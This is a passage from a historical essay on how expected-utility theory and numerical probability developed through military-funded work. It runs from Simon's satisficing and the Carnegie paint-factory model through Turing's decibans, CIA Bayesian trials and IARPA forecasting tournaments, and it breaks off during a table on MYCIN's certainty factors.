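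An economist would reply that she should maximise the saving minus the cost of searching. If her best quote so far saves $7,000, another quote could add $1,000, $2,000 or $3,000, with a one-in-ten chance of each. That is worth $600 on average, so she should pay $500 for it. If her best quote saves $8,000, another is worth only $300 on average, so she should stop. The best aspiration level is therefore $8,000, and an officer who sets it there is maximising.

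She can make that calculation only if she knows how the quotes are distributed, and she would have to collect quotes to find out. If she guesses an aspiration level of $7,000, she loses only $80 on average. Even a level of $3,000, which is far too low, leaves her with about $5,875, more than she would keep after getting all ten quotes. Simon also expected aspiration levels to correct themselves, rising when satisfactory options are easy to find and falling when they are scarce.

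### The paint factory

Simon knew how hard optimisation was in practice because the armed forces were paying him to do it. In *The Cold War Hot House for Modeling Strategies*, Klein describes two contracts at Carnegie's new business school. In 1949 Dantzig's Project SCOOP and the Bureau of the Budget gave the school a three-year grant to study how firms plan production, so that the Air Force could estimate how industry would respond to a war. A Navy contract on industrial planning followed in 1952 and covered the unfinished work when the Pentagon closed SCOOP in 1953.

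The clients wanted rules that ordinary managers could use. William Cooper, the economist who ran the Air Force project, promised not to count the research as complete until practising administrators could understand and use its tools. SCOOP's computers could not solve the Air Force's full planning problem, so its staff had already compromised by breaking the problem into smaller models that they could solve but that gave less than the best plan.

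For the Navy, Simon worked with Charles Holt, Franco Modigliani and John Muth on a paint factory near Pittsburgh that regularly made about 1,500 items. Each month the manager had to set production and the size of the workforce without knowing what customers would order. A full solution needed the probability of every level of demand for every future month, which nobody had. To get around this, the team approximated the factory's costs with a quadratic function, in which the cost of a mistake grows with the square of its size.

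The simplest case shows why that helps. If the factory makes x gallons, demand turns out to be D, and the cost of the mismatch is (x − D)², then the expected cost is

E[(x − D)²] = (x − E[D])² + Var(D),

where Var(D), the variance, measures how widely demand is spread. The manager can't affect the second term, so he should make x equal to average demand. If demand is equally likely to be 90 or 110 gallons, he should make 100. If it is equally likely to be 50 or 150, he should still make 100. Simon proved a general version for plans that run over many periods. The manager can replace each uncertain quantity with its average and then plan as if he were certain.

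In exchange for this convenience, the simple formula treats being 50 gallons short as no worse than having 50 gallons too many. The Navy's storeroom model treated shortages as worse, with a heavy penalty for running out.

The team could work out the factory's rule in three hours with a desk calculator, and a clerk could apply it each month in five minutes. They compared the rule with six years of the factory's actual decisions and concluded that it would have cut costs by 8.5% a year. Even if the managers had estimated their costs at double or half the true figure, the resulting decisions would have cost only 11% more than decisions made with the right figure.

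Klein argues that military needs produced a mathematics of rational choice and also tied it to what people could compute. In her account, Simon reasoned that if experts had to simplify a paint factory before they could optimise it, economists should not assume that shopkeepers and consumers optimise without simplifying. He published his behavioural model in 1955, the same year as the team's first paper on its optimal rule for the factory.

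Here the patrons influenced the content of a theory by demanding usable rules. But their demand can't fully explain the origin of bounded rationality, because Simon had already criticised the economists' picture of the firm in *Administrative Behavior* in 1947, before either contract. The contracts also didn't push everyone in the same direction. Muth, funded by the same Navy money, decided that economic models "do not assume enough rationality", and proposed that firms' expectations match the predictions of the relevant economic theory. Economists later built rational-expectations macroeconomics on this idea, which is very different from satisficing.

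### The Logic Theorist and the General Problem Solver

Simon's ideas reached AI through two computer programs he wrote with Allen Newell, a RAND mathematician who moved to Carnegie, and Clifford Shaw, a RAND programmer. According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), the Air Force paid for almost all of the first program, the Logic Theorist, through RAND. Much of the programming took place on RAND's computer, the Johnniac, named after von Neumann.

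The Logic Theorist proved theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, the treatise on logic by Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell. It worked backwards from the statement to be proved, looking for axioms or earlier theorems from which it would follow. Each possible step opened up others, and the resulting tree of possibilities soon grew too large to search. The program therefore used heuristics, rules of thumb that usually help but can fail, to cut off unpromising branches, and it stopped at the first proof it found. In 1957 Newell, Shaw and Simon reported that it had proved 38 of the 52 theorems they gave it.

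The General Problem Solver, which first ran in 1957, separated its search method from the subject matter. A user described a problem as a starting state, a goal and a set of operators, which are actions that change one state into another. The program compared the current state with the goal, picked a difference and looked for an operator that would reduce it. If it couldn't apply that operator yet, it set a new goal of reaching a state where it could.

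Suppose the goal is to have a crate on an island, and the crate is in a warehouse. The difference is the crate's location. A boat can reduce that difference, but it can only load at the dock, so getting the crate to the dock becomes the new goal. A lorry can do that, but it has no fuel, so the next goal is to fill the tank. Once the tank is full, the program can work back through the earlier goals.

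This procedure doesn't account for how likely the boat is to sink or how much the crate is worth. A state either meets the goal or doesn't. If there are two ways to reach the island, the program doesn't rank the safer one higher unless the user has written safety into the goal.

The historian Thomas Haigh recounts in *Conjoined Twins*, published in Communications of the ACM, that the method worked very well on textbook logic but the General Problem Solver disappointed elsewhere. Symbolic AI, which manipulates symbols according to rules, still came to dominate the field. Newell, Simon, John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky, who all took this approach, were among the first 11 winners of the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour. In a citation study that Haigh cites, neural network research was more prominent than symbolic research until the early 1960s, but received far fewer citations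 in the 1970s and 1980s.

Those citations compare symbolic AI with neural networks and don't bear directly on expected utility. They do show that funding didn't decide the contest between the two approaches, since the Navy had funded Frank Rosenblatt's perceptrons, the best-known early neural networks.

### Alchemy at RAND

RAND also published a sharp attack on this research, Hubert Dreyfus's *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, in December 1965. Dreyfus, a philosopher at MIT whose brother Stuart worked with Bellman on dynamic programming, had spent the summer of 1964 at RAND as a consultant.

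Dreyfus described the same pattern of quick success on simple cases, followed by very little progress, in game playing, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition. He blamed the assumption that people think by following rules one step at a time. A good chess player, he argued, first notices at the edge of her attention that part of the board looks weak, and only then starts to search by counting out moves. He also objected that programmers had separated the essential features of a problem from the inessential ones before their problem-solving programs started, which he thought was the part that took insight.

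Chess was a poor example for Dreyfus to rely on. A program written at MIT beat him in 1967, and phones can now run programs that beat grandmasters and search far more positions than any person could. The objection about who picks out the essentials has held up better, and it isn't specific to Simon's approach. Someone also had to exclude vinegar from the foods Dantzig's computer could choose.

### ARPA's money

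AI did not start as a military programme. The 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth College that gave the field its name was funded with $7,500 from the Rockefeller Foundation, where Warren Weaver was at first sceptical. The following year, McCarthy and Minsky set up their project at MIT by verbal agreement with the head of a military-funded laboratory, who offered them a room, two programmers, a secretary and a keypunch machine.

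The scale of funding changed in 1962, when ARPA opened an office for computing research under the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider. Project MAC, its large computing project at MIT, spent roughly $770,000 of its $2.3 million a year on AI, with few specific objectives. Stanford and Carnegie became the other main centres. Newell said later that nothing like ARPA's effort "had been in our wildest imaginings". The Stanford Artificial Intelligence Project (1972) claimed that proper research computers for AI did not exist until ARPA paid for them, though it was also asking for more money.

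Licklider justified the spending by arguing that AI would be essential to military command and control. But the National Research Council reports that for 10 to 15 years the leading researchers could treat their work as essentially free of immediate applications. Haigh's *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, in Communications of the ACM, adds that ARPA funded well-connected groups without competitive review or promised results. It quotes Philip Agre, who trained at MIT and wrote that if AI was a servant of the military, "it enjoyed a wildly indulgent master." Haigh is inclined to see AI's founders as "brilliant boondogglers" who diverted a little Cold War money to their own obsessions.

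Even a lenient funder can influence a field by choosing whom to fund. ARPA's choice made three laboratories rich, and their leaders all favoured symbolic methods over numerical ones. There is no sign that ARPA picked them for their theory of rationality. It seems to have picked people it knew, and Licklider had taught at MIT.

Congress tried to tighten the rules in November 1969. An amendment named after Senator Mike Mansfield barred the Pentagon from funding research without "a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation". (Haigh dates the restriction to 1973, but the government's auditors were already reviewing its effects in 1970.)

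GAO's *Implementation of 1970 Defense Procurement Authorization Act* found that the Army, Navy and Air Force had examined about 6,600 projects and disqualified 434. The disqualified projects with money in that year's budget accounted for $8.8 million, about 2% of the total for research. The Navy ended 14 years of research on tooth decay because most sailors don't stay long enough to benefit. ARPA disqualified nothing. Its director told Congress that he and his deputy had already reviewed every project in 1967 and 1968 and turned the agency towards defence. GAO's auditors were not entirely persuaded and questioned several projects, including a $9.6 million one to build computer tools for behavioural scientists.

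The amendment had less direct effect on AI than is commonly believed. ARPA's money for the three main laboratories hardly fell, according to the National Research Council, but its managers began to ask for interim reports and tangible results. The wider field kept growing, and membership of the main American society for AI researchers rose from 1,241 in 1973 to about 3,500 in 1978. The new test was military usefulness, which a search program could show as easily as one that maximised expected utility.

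### Search and optimisation

Most of this counter-case fails if satisficing is really optimisation in another form, and Simon himself supplied some of the evidence that it is. In an appendix to the 1955 paper, he used the same backward calculation as Bellman's to find the best acceptance price for someone selling a house who gets a new offer each day. Suppose each offer is equally likely to be $12,000, $15,000 or $18,000, and the seller must take whatever comes on the last day. He can expect $15,000 on average that day, so on the day before he should refuse anything less. His average then rises to $16,000, which is the lowest price he should accept one day earlier.

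Simon answered that the seller needs virtually complete information about future offers to do this. A real seller, he said, starts with a high price, watches the offers and adjusts, "without ever making probability calculations". He accepted that if people could measure the costs of searching and the value of what they find, one could speak of an optimal amount of persistence. But his central claim was that they generally can't, and that they also have no fixed weights for trading one goal against another. A later change of wording suggests that he came to distinguish rationality from optimization more sharply. The 1953 paper discusses the limits that define "the problem of optimization for the organism", and the 1955 version of the sentence replaces "optimization" with "rationality".

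Haigh argues more broadly that much of AI's work on search was mathematically close to optimisation. His example is A*, a method that researchers in California published in 1968 while programming a robot called Shakey to navigate. A* keeps extending whichever route has the lowest total of distance travelled and estimated distance remaining. As long as the estimates are never too high, the first complete route it selects is the shortest. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra had earlier devised a closely related method with no connection to AI.

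He is right about A*, which minimises a quantity and guarantees the minimum. The Logic Theorist did neither. Someone could still describe its goal as a utility function that gives 1 to any proof and 0 to everything else, but all proofs would then be equally good, and the function would not help to find one. As Ortega and colleagues point out, any behaviour is optimal under a suitable objective. Later AI researchers did try to define the best use of limited computation. Some historians also place Simon within Cold War rationality because he kept its faith in formal procedures.

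Expected-utility maximisation requires a designer to supply probabilities and a common scale for everything that matters. The General Problem Solver needed neither, but its user still had to state a goal precisely enough for a machine to check, and RAND's planners had found even that difficult.

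## Intelligence agencies and numerical probability

The code-breakers at Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime centre for reading enemy signals, were looking for the setting of the German cipher machine that turned a message into readable German instead of nonsense. This goal was precise enough for a machine to check, so they didn't need to argue about what to maximise, but they did need to know which settings were probable enough to be worth testing.

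Intelligence agencies have returned to the probability half of expected utility theory ever since. One hypothesis is that they adopted the theory's probabilities and left its utilities to the politicians and commanders who read their reports. The CIA's experiments fit this hypothesis well, but it does not fit the career of I. J. (Jack) Good, a mathematician who learned his statistics at Bletchley.

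### Decibans

The operator of a German naval Enigma machine chose three wheels out of eight and put them in order, giving 8 × 7 × 6 = 336 possible arrangements. Bletchley's Bombe, a machine Alan Turing had designed to test settings, needed about 20 minutes for each. Zabell (2023), in *The Secret Life of I. J. Good*, calculates that one Bombe would have taken about 112 hours to try them all. Turing therefore invented Banburismus, a pencil-and-paper method that could often identify the right-hand wheel first. That left 42 arrangements, which one Bombe could test in 14 hours.

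Banburismus depended on adding up many small pieces of evidence. Turing (2015), in *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography*, explains the arithmetic for newcomers. (The year is that of a typeset edition. Britain kept the paper secret until 2012, but Turing gives Hitler's age as 52, so he wrote that page between April 1941 and April 1942.) His rule, a form of Bayes' theorem, is:

odds after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence if the theory is true) ÷ P(evidence if it is false).

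The ratio of the two probabilities is called the likelihood ratio, and Turing, like Wald, added up the logarithms of these ratios. Ten times the logarithm to base 10 gives a score in decibans, and ten decibans make a ban. The name comes from Banbury, where printers made the sheets for the work.

Turing's own example is a man who has died, perhaps of heart failure, which he supposes kills one man in five. He made up the other figures too:

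| Evidence | Chance if heart failure | Chance if another cause | Decibans |
|---|---|---|---|
| He died in bed | 2/3 | 1/4 | 4.3 |
| His father died of heart failure | 2/5 | 1/6 | 3.8 |
| His bedroom was on the ground floor | 1/2 | 1/20 | 10.0 |

The evidence totals 18.1 decibans. The starting odds of 1 to 4 are equivalent to −6 decibans, so the final score is 12.1, or odds of about 16 to 1 in favour of heart failure. Adding the scores is valid only if the pieces of evidence are independent once the cause of death is known.

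For Enigma, the staff laid one message above another and counted matching letters. About one letter in 17 matched if both machines had been in the same position at each letter, and only about one in 26 if they had not. A match therefore scores 10 × log₁₀(26/17) = 1.85 decibans in favour of the alignment, and a mismatch scores −0.09. Over 200 letters, the longest message the Germans allowed, a correct alignment produces about 12 matches and a total of only 4 decibans. With 50 equally likely alignments, each one starts at −17 decibans. Counting single letters was therefore not enough, so Turing gave extra points for runs of matches, because German messages shared whole words.

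The staff added scores until they had enough evidence to act. Turing had independently devised a sequential test like Wald's. Good, who joined him in May 1941, noticed that the staff were recording scores to a tenth of a deciban and worked out that rounding to the nearest half-deciban would lose little evidence. The change halved the time Banburismus took.

Utilities had a small part in this. Good (1979), in *A. M. Turing's Statistical Work in World War II*, recalls that Turing used search trees, but "not with the full explicit apparatus of expected utilities". To judge in advance whether Banburismus would work, Turing calculated how much evidence it would yield on average. Good used a related measure as a "quasi-utility" in secret work. The amount of evidence is a reasonable substitute for value when everyone wants to know the same thing, such as the position of a wheel, but a poor one when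 some facts matter much more than others.

Part of this work later reached AI as a method for estimating probabilities that did not involve utilities. The Germans picked three-letter groups from a codebook, and Turing needed the probabilities of groups he had rarely or never seen. His solution implies, for example, that if 300 groups have each appeared exactly once in 1,000 observations, the chance that the next group will be new is about 30%. Good published the method in 1953, with Turing's permission and without mentioning codes. Speech recognition researchers later used it to estimate the probabilities of word sequences that were missing from their data.

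### "Rational Decisions" and the cost of thinking

After three years at the University of Manchester, Good returned to secret work in 1948 at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and stayed until 1959. While there, he gave a lecture to the Royal Statistical Society in September 1951 that became *Rational Decisions*. In it he recommended maximising expected utility and generalised Wald's theory of decisions. The paper was first printed in 1952, two years before Savage's book, and reprinted in 1992.

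Good's employment at GCHQ is the clearest link between an intelligence agency and the complete theory, but nothing in Zabell's account suggests that GCHQ asked for a theory of rational behaviour. Good had already used Bayes' theorem every day at Bletchley. Zabell credits Turing with Good's lifelong Bayesian outlook, but also mentions earlier influences, including Frank Ramsey.

The lecture also described a scheme for dividing the work between an expert who knows the probabilities and an employer who makes the decision. The employer pays the expert in proportion to log(2p) if an event to which he gave probability p happens, and log(2 − 2p) if it doesn't. An expert who always says 50% earns nothing. If he believes the chance is 80%, then with logarithms to base 2 he can expect 0.28 units if he says so, but only 0.08 if he exaggerates and says 95%. The expert therefore earns most, on average,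 by reporting the probability he believes, and he never has to know what the employer wants. The scheme would have suited an agency that supplied probabilities and left the utilities to its readers.

Good later questioned whether a rational person should maximise expected utility regardless of the effort involved. In "Twenty-Seven Principles of Rationality" (1971), he called that ideal type I rationality and distinguished it from type II rationality, which also takes the effort of thinking into account. Good had followed the type II principle when he rounded the decibans, as does the purchasing officer who stops asking for quotes when the next one costs more than it is worth.

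Suppose a chess program's best move so far gives it a 60% chance of winning, and a rival move seems to give 54%. Another ten seconds of search has a 20% chance of showing that the rival move gives 70%, and an 80% chance of showing that it gives 50%. The program would switch moves only in the first case, so the search adds an average of 0.2 × 10 = 2 percentage points to its chance of winning. The program should keep searching if using ten seconds of the clock lowers that chance by 1 point, but should move if it lowers it by 3.

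AI researchers took up this idea in the 1980s. Eric Horvitz, at Stanford, studied how a program with limited time should divide it between deliberating and acting. In *Do the Right Thing* (1991), Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald treated each computation as an action whose benefit had to be weighed against the time it took. Working out the value of a computation is itself a computation, so they used quick estimates that looked only one step ahead. Russell later looked for the best program a given machine could run, an approach known as bounded optimality.

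Simon answered the same problem differently. He thought that people generally can't measure what further search is worth. Good kept the principle of maximising expected utility and included the disutility of thinking in the calculation.

### What did "serious possibility" mean?

The CIA's analysts had a more basic problem than Good's. In March 1951 an official estimate called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". A few days later the head of the State Department's policy planning staff asked Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, what odds that meant. Kent recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that he personally put them at about 65/35 in favour of an attack. This jolted his questioner, who had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the wording, and their answers ranged from 20/80 to 80/20.

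Kent and a colleague, the lawyer Max Foster, tried to fix the vocabulary. They began with 11 phrases and attached odds to them, but soon saw that neither the evidence nor the reader could sustain such fine distinctions. They started again from the numbers and settled on five grades:

| Phrase | Chance |
|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93%, give or take about 6 |
| Probable | 75%, give or take about 12 |
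| Chances about even | 50%, give or take about 10 |
| Probably not | 30%, give or take about 10 |
| Almost certainly not | 7%, give or take about 5 |

Sherman Kent's "Words of Estimative Probability" reserved "possible", without a modifier, for important matters on which nobody could give odds. This departs from Savage's theory, in which a rational person has a probability for every event.

Kent called his opponents "poets" and his own side "mathematicians". The poets thought he was giving language a bogus precision, and pointed out that many readers were poets too and would miss the intended meaning. Kent admitted this and said he deplored it. He never got the chart into every estimate, and had long since given up trying by the time he published the essay in 1964. In a note above the essay, the CIA's editors concede that his attempt to put numbers on such judgments "did not prevail". Wark's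 companion survey, *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, found general agreement about "probable" and much disagreement about other terms.

Kent's chart deals only with probabilities, but he could not keep utilities out entirely. In a footnote, he worries about how to describe something important that has a 30% chance of being true. The chart requires the word "improbable", which is accurate but would sound more reassuring than the writer intends. A reader has to decide what to do, and a 30% chance of war calls for more preparation than a 30% chance of a cabinet reshuffle. Kent also observes that when analysts say a country is willing "to risk" something, they mean that its leaders have weighed the odds of an unwanted result against how bad it would be. Estimators therefore had to deal with the utilities of foreign governments.

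### Bayes' theorem at the CIA

Kent wanted analysts to say clearly what they believed. A few years later, some of his successors began to doubt that analysts drew the right conclusions from their evidence. This doubt came from university psychologists, especially Ward Edwards at the University of Michigan, and the government funded some of their research.

In a typical experiment, one box holds 60% red poker chips and another holds 40%. A student draws chips from one of them, replacing each, and has to say which box it is. Each red chip multiplies the odds that it is the mostly red box by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and each blue one divides them by 1.5. After 12 reds and 8 blues, the odds should be 1.5⁴, or about 5 to 1. Zlotnick reports in *A Theorem for Prediction* that students adjusted their odds in the right direction but not far enough. They did the same with invented intelligence reports, typically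 giving odds of 2 to 1 in favour of war when their own judgments of the separate items implied 19 to 1.

This suggested a division of labour between people and machines. Analysts would judge how much more likely each item of evidence was under one hypothesis than under another, and machines would combine these judgements using Bayes' theorem. *The Role of Plausible Reasoning Within Military Intelligence* (Blunt, Luckie and colleagues, 1967), written under a contract with the Office of Naval Research, proposed the theorem as a model for solving intelligence problems.

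The CIA's first completed test, in 1967, replayed the evidence from before the Cuban missile crisis. Jack Zlotnick, a CIA analyst, describes starting the replay at January 1962, with odds of 1 to 10 that the Soviet Union would ship strategic missiles to Cuba.

One later item was a report about a Cuban, perhaps Che Guevara, who had described the NATO countries as a belt of bases surrounding the Soviet Union and said that in September Cuba would be the belt's "buckle". The remark hinted at Soviet bases in Cuba. In the analysis, it was 1.5 times as likely if missiles were coming as if they were not, but the report had only a 50% chance of being accurate. The simplest version of the CIA's formula uses this reliability as an exponent, so the report multiplied the odds by 1.5⁰·⁵, or 1.22. Signs of friction between Castro and Moscow lowered the odds, multiplying them by 0.86. Together the two items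 raised the odds by about 6%.

By mid-September the calculation gave odds of 1 to 3, which supported the official estimate that the Soviet Union would probably not send missiles. By the end of the first week of October it gave even odds, about a week before an American spy plane photographed the missiles. These results depend on the starting odds. If the analysis had begun at 1 to 100, the same evidence would have brought it only to 1 to 10. Zlotnick saw this problem and suggested that an analyst might do best to report only how far the evidence had shifted the odds. Another weakness is that the people who chose the ratios in 1967 already knew that the Soviet Union had sent missiles.

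The next trial took place before the outcome was known. In August 1969 some intelligence officers warned that the Soviet Union would probably attack China within a month. Fisk's *The Sino-Soviet Border Dispute* describes how six senior analysts from different CIA offices first estimated the probability of an attack in September, with answers ranging from 0.20 to 0.85. Each week they listed the events that had influenced them, and a coordinator combined the lists. Each analyst then judged how likely every event was if war was coming and if it was not. Bayes' theorem turned these answers into a running probability, which Fisk compared with the analyst's own weekly estimate.

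There was no attack. The calculated probability had always been lower than the intuitive one, and so closer to the truth, for five of the six analysts, but it was always higher, and so further from the truth, for the analyst who had started at 0.85. One month without an attack is too little evidence to tell whether the method makes analysts more accurate or just surer of what they already think. Fisk valued the method as a record of how each analyst weighed the evidence, and did not claim that it was better at forecasting. It showed, for example, that one analyst thought the Soviet premier's visit to Peking irrelevant, while another took it as a strong sign of peace.

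The CIA's Office of Political Research used the method regularly between 1974 and 1976, for reports on Vietnam, the Sino-Soviet border and the Middle East. Schweitzer, in *Bayesian Analysis for Intelligence*, gives a simplified example. An analyst thinks there is a 10% chance that Israel is planning to attack Syria. The Israeli finance minister then says that the economy is one of war and scarcity. The analyst gives a 99% chance of such a remark if an attack is coming and 80% if not. The new probability is

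(0.1 × 0.99) ÷ (0.1 × 0.99 + 0.9 × 0.8) = 0.12.

Readers liked the reports, although Schweitzer suspected that they liked the graphs more than the theorem. Some analysts adjusted their answers to get the result they wanted, so the office stopped putting names on the calculated lines and gave the analysts a separate chart for their hunches. The forecasts were correct, but they predicted only that nothing would happen.

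Zlotnick, in *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, illustrates a deeper difficulty with President Kennedy's public warnings to the Soviet Union in 1962 against putting missiles in Cuba. An analyst applying the theorem mechanically would raise the odds that missiles were on their way, because such warnings were more likely if a shipment was coming. But Kennedy gave the warnings to deter the shipment, so they might have lowered the odds. Decibans suited Enigma because the wheels did not react to the code-breakers. Analysts studying governments, which do react, need a theory of what those governments want.

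None of these trials dealt with what the American government wanted. Suppose Schweitzer's analyst is right that the chance of an attack is 12%, and that putting American forces on alert would prevent all the harm of a surprise. The alert is then worthwhile if that harm would be more than about eight times as bad as the alert itself. The reports included the 12% but no comparison of the two harms. Zlotnick wanted warnings without constant false alarms, which implies some view of how bad each kind of mistake is, but he put no numbers on it.

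Some readers wanted the work divided in this way. Marchio (2014), in *If the Weatherman Can*, quotes a Pentagon official who in 1974 wanted to see the evidence so that a reader could "draw his own conclusions", or failing that, a clear statement of the uncertainty. In January 1976 the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service, began putting percentages on its judgments. General Samuel Wilson, who soon became its director, thought that if weather forecasters could do it, so could his analysts. The agency surveyed 750 readers. Only 128 replied, but most of them approved, and the agency made the percentages routine that July. The practice faded within a few years, mainly, Marchio thinks, because the officials who had pushed for it left.

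### Defence money and human error

ARPA was more willing to fund work on utilities. In the 1970s it funded a research programme on decision-making, much of it through Decisions and Designs, a consulting firm in Virginia. The firm's *Handbook for Decision Analysis* (1977) taught officials to quantify how much they valued outcomes as well as how likely those outcomes were. The hypothesis about leaving utilities to others therefore applies to intelligence agencies, not to the Pentagon as a whole.

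The programme also paid for research on how badly people handle probabilities. In 1974 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published "Judgment under Uncertainty: Heuristics and Biases" in *Science*. They acknowledged that ARPA supported the research, that the Office of Naval Research monitored it under a contract with the Oregon Research Institute, and that the Hebrew University of Jerusalem gave additional support.

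One experiment in the paper tests whether people follow Bayes' theorem. Participants read short descriptions of people and judged how likely each person was to be an engineer rather than a lawyer. The researchers told one group that the descriptions came from a set of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and told another group the reverse. By Bayes' theorem, the first group's odds on "engineer" should have been (70/30) ÷ (30/70), or about 5.4, times the second group's for the same description. The two groups gave almost the same answers. When a description contained nothing relevant, both groups put the probability of "engineer" at 50%, but when they had no description, they used the proportions correctly.

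Edwards's students had given too little weight to new evidence, while these participants ignored what they already knew in favour of a worthless description. Tversky and Kahneman explained both errors by saying that people judge probability by how closely the evidence resembles the hypothesis. Suppose an urn holds red and white balls, two-thirds of one colour and one-third of the other. A sample of 4 red and 1 white looks more like a mostly red urn than a sample of 12 red and 8 white. But the larger sample is stronger evidence that the urn is mostly red, with odds of 2⁴ = 16 to 1 rather than 2³ = 8 to 1.

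This was a problem for the CIA's division of labour, which relied on analysts to judge single items of evidence well. If a vivid or typical-looking report distorts an analyst's likelihood ratio, Bayes' theorem carries the error into the final probability.

Defence money had paid for strong evidence that people don't reason as the theory requires. It also supported criticism of expected utility itself. Kahneman and Tversky thanked ARPA again in "Prospect Theory" (1979), their rival account of how people choose between gambles. But the 1974 paper treated the rules of probability as the standard of correct judgment and departures from them as errors. A reader could conclude either that the theory described people wrongly or that people needed help from machines that followed it.

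### The forecasting tournament

IARPA, the research agency that American intelligence set up in the 2000s on ARPA's model, tried to find out which kind of help works. From 2011 to 2015 it ran a tournament in which university teams recruited volunteers to forecast world events. It asked about 500 questions with clear answers and deadlines, such as whether a leader would lose office by a given date. Forecasters could change their probabilities daily, and IARPA scored each team's combined forecast for each day.

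It used a score that Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau had published in 1950, so intelligence analysts finally had to do what the weatherman did. For a yes-or-no question, someone who gives probability q to "yes" scores

2(1 − q)² if the answer is yes, and 2q² if it is no.

A score of zero is perfect and 2 is the worst possible. A forecast of 80% scores 0.08 if the event happens and 1.28 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 50% scores 0.5 either way. If the forecaster believes the chance is p but states q, the expected score is 2(q − p)² + 2p(1 − p). As in the paint factory, only the first term can be controlled, and it is smallest when q equals p. The score therefore rewards honesty, as Good's logarithmic fee does, but it penalises errors made with certainty less severely. A forecaster who was certain and wrong would score 2, but would lose an infinite amount under Good's fee.

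Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner report that it beat IARPA's control group by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second, after which IARPA dropped the other university teams. About an hour of training in probability improved accuracy by roughly 10%, and working in teams also helped. The project put its top 2% of forecasters, whom it called superforecasters, in teams together. They continued to do well, which would be unlikely if their earlier success had been luck.

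The project also made its combined forecasts more accurate by pushing them towards 0 or 100%. Suppose three people start at even odds, and each finds separate evidence that brings them to 70%. Their average is 70%, but by Turing's arithmetic each has found 3.7 decibans of evidence, and the total of 11 decibans means odds of almost 13 to 1, or 93%. If all three got their evidence from the same newspaper, the combined forecast should stay at 70%. Members of most crowds share some of their evidence, so the project used past questions to work out how far to push the forecasts.

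The project's forecasts also beat a prediction market in which intelligence analysts, who had access to secrets, traded on the same questions. The project and the market combined opinions in different ways, so the result doesn't show how much of the difference came from the forecasters, although people often quote it as proof that amateurs are better than spies.

IARPA's next tournament, the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, began in 2017 and combined people with machines. Language models then made fully automatic forecasters practical. In 2024 Danny Halawi and colleagues at Berkeley built a system that searched the news and came close to the average accuracy of human crowds on forecasting websites. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped to found, reported that superforecasters still outperformed the best language model on its ForecastBench test, with an adjusted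 Brier score of 0.081 against the model's 0.101 (lower is better). Based on the trend, it projected that the models would match superforecasters in about November 2026.

The tournament fits the hypothesis in that IARPA asked for probabilities and left their use to others. But a scoring rule is also an objective function, and IARPA chose it. To get the best average score, a forecaster should work hardest on the questions where effort improves the score most, whether or not they matter to anyone. Human forecasters may care about a war for reasons unrelated to their score. In 2025 Benjamin Turtel and colleagues trained a language model to forecast, using the Brier score as its reward. Unless someone weights the questions, the penalty for such a model is the same for a bad forecast about a minor election as for an equally bad one about a war.

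## How AI adopted expected utility in the 1980s and 1990s

Savage's theory was already 17 years old when Good published his principles of rationality in 1971. A few early medical diagnosis programs had used its probabilities, and some had also used its utilities. AI researchers then largely gave up on both until the second half of the 1980s.

Part of the reason was the number of probabilities involved. A program that considers ten diseases, which a patient may have in any combination, and ten symptoms needs more than a million probabilities. If it assumes that each patient has exactly one of the diseases, and that the symptoms are independent of each other in people with the same disease, it needs only 109. *Decision Analysis and Expert Systems* (Henrion, Breese and Horvitz, 1991) reports that one program of this simpler kind correctly diagnosed more than 90% of patients with acute abdominal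 pain, while expert physicians averaged between 65% and 80%. But real patients can have two diseases at once, and symptoms tend to occur together, so critics called the method "idiot's Bayes". The programs were also awkward to use.

AI researchers also had a different idea of rationality. John McCarthy proposed in 1958 that an agent should take any action it believes is guaranteed to achieve one of its goals, and Allen Newell repeated the idea in 1981. Doctors rarely have an action that is guaranteed to work, so the builders of expert systems had to add a way to handle uncertainty.

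### Mr Holmes's burglar alarm

The best-known addition was the certainty factor. Edward Shortliffe and Bruce Buchanan devised it in the mid-1970s for MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on meningitis and blood infections. An expert gave each rule a number between −1 and 1 for how much the evidence should raise or lower belief in the conclusion.

In *The Certainty-Factor Model*, written in about 1990, Heckerman explains certainty factors with an example. Mr Holmes's neighbour Dr Watson, a practical joker, telephones to say that Holmes's burglar alarm is ringing. Mrs Gibbons, who is more reliable, reports the same. Watson's report supports "alarm" with a certainty factor of 0.5, and Gibbons's with 0.9. Two positive factors a and b combine as a + b − ab, which gives 0.95. The rule from "alarm" to "burglary" has a factor of 0.99, so the factor for a burglary is 0.95 × 0.99, or about 0.94.

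This way of combining certainty factors has more basis in probability than it seems to. In *Probabilistic Interpretation for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* (1985), Heckerman connected the factors to the likelihood ratio, the quantity Turing had used at Bletchley. For a ratio λ of 1 or more, the factor is (λ − 1)/λ. Watson's 0.5 therefore corresponds to a ratio of 2, and Mrs Gibbons's 0.9 to a ratio of 10. The combined 0.95 corresponds to a ratio of 20, the product that Bayes' theorem requires if the two calls are independent given the state of the alarm.

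The trouble starts when Holmes remembers that earthquakes can set off the alarm, and then hears on the radio that there has been one. The table compares the certainty factors with the probabilities that follow from Heckerman's own figures for the story:

| Evidence | Certainty factor for burglary | Probability that the alarm rang | Probability of burglary |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1% | 0.01% |
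| Both calls | 0.94 | 17% | 0.16% |
| Both calls and the newscast | 0.99 | 73% | 0.06% |

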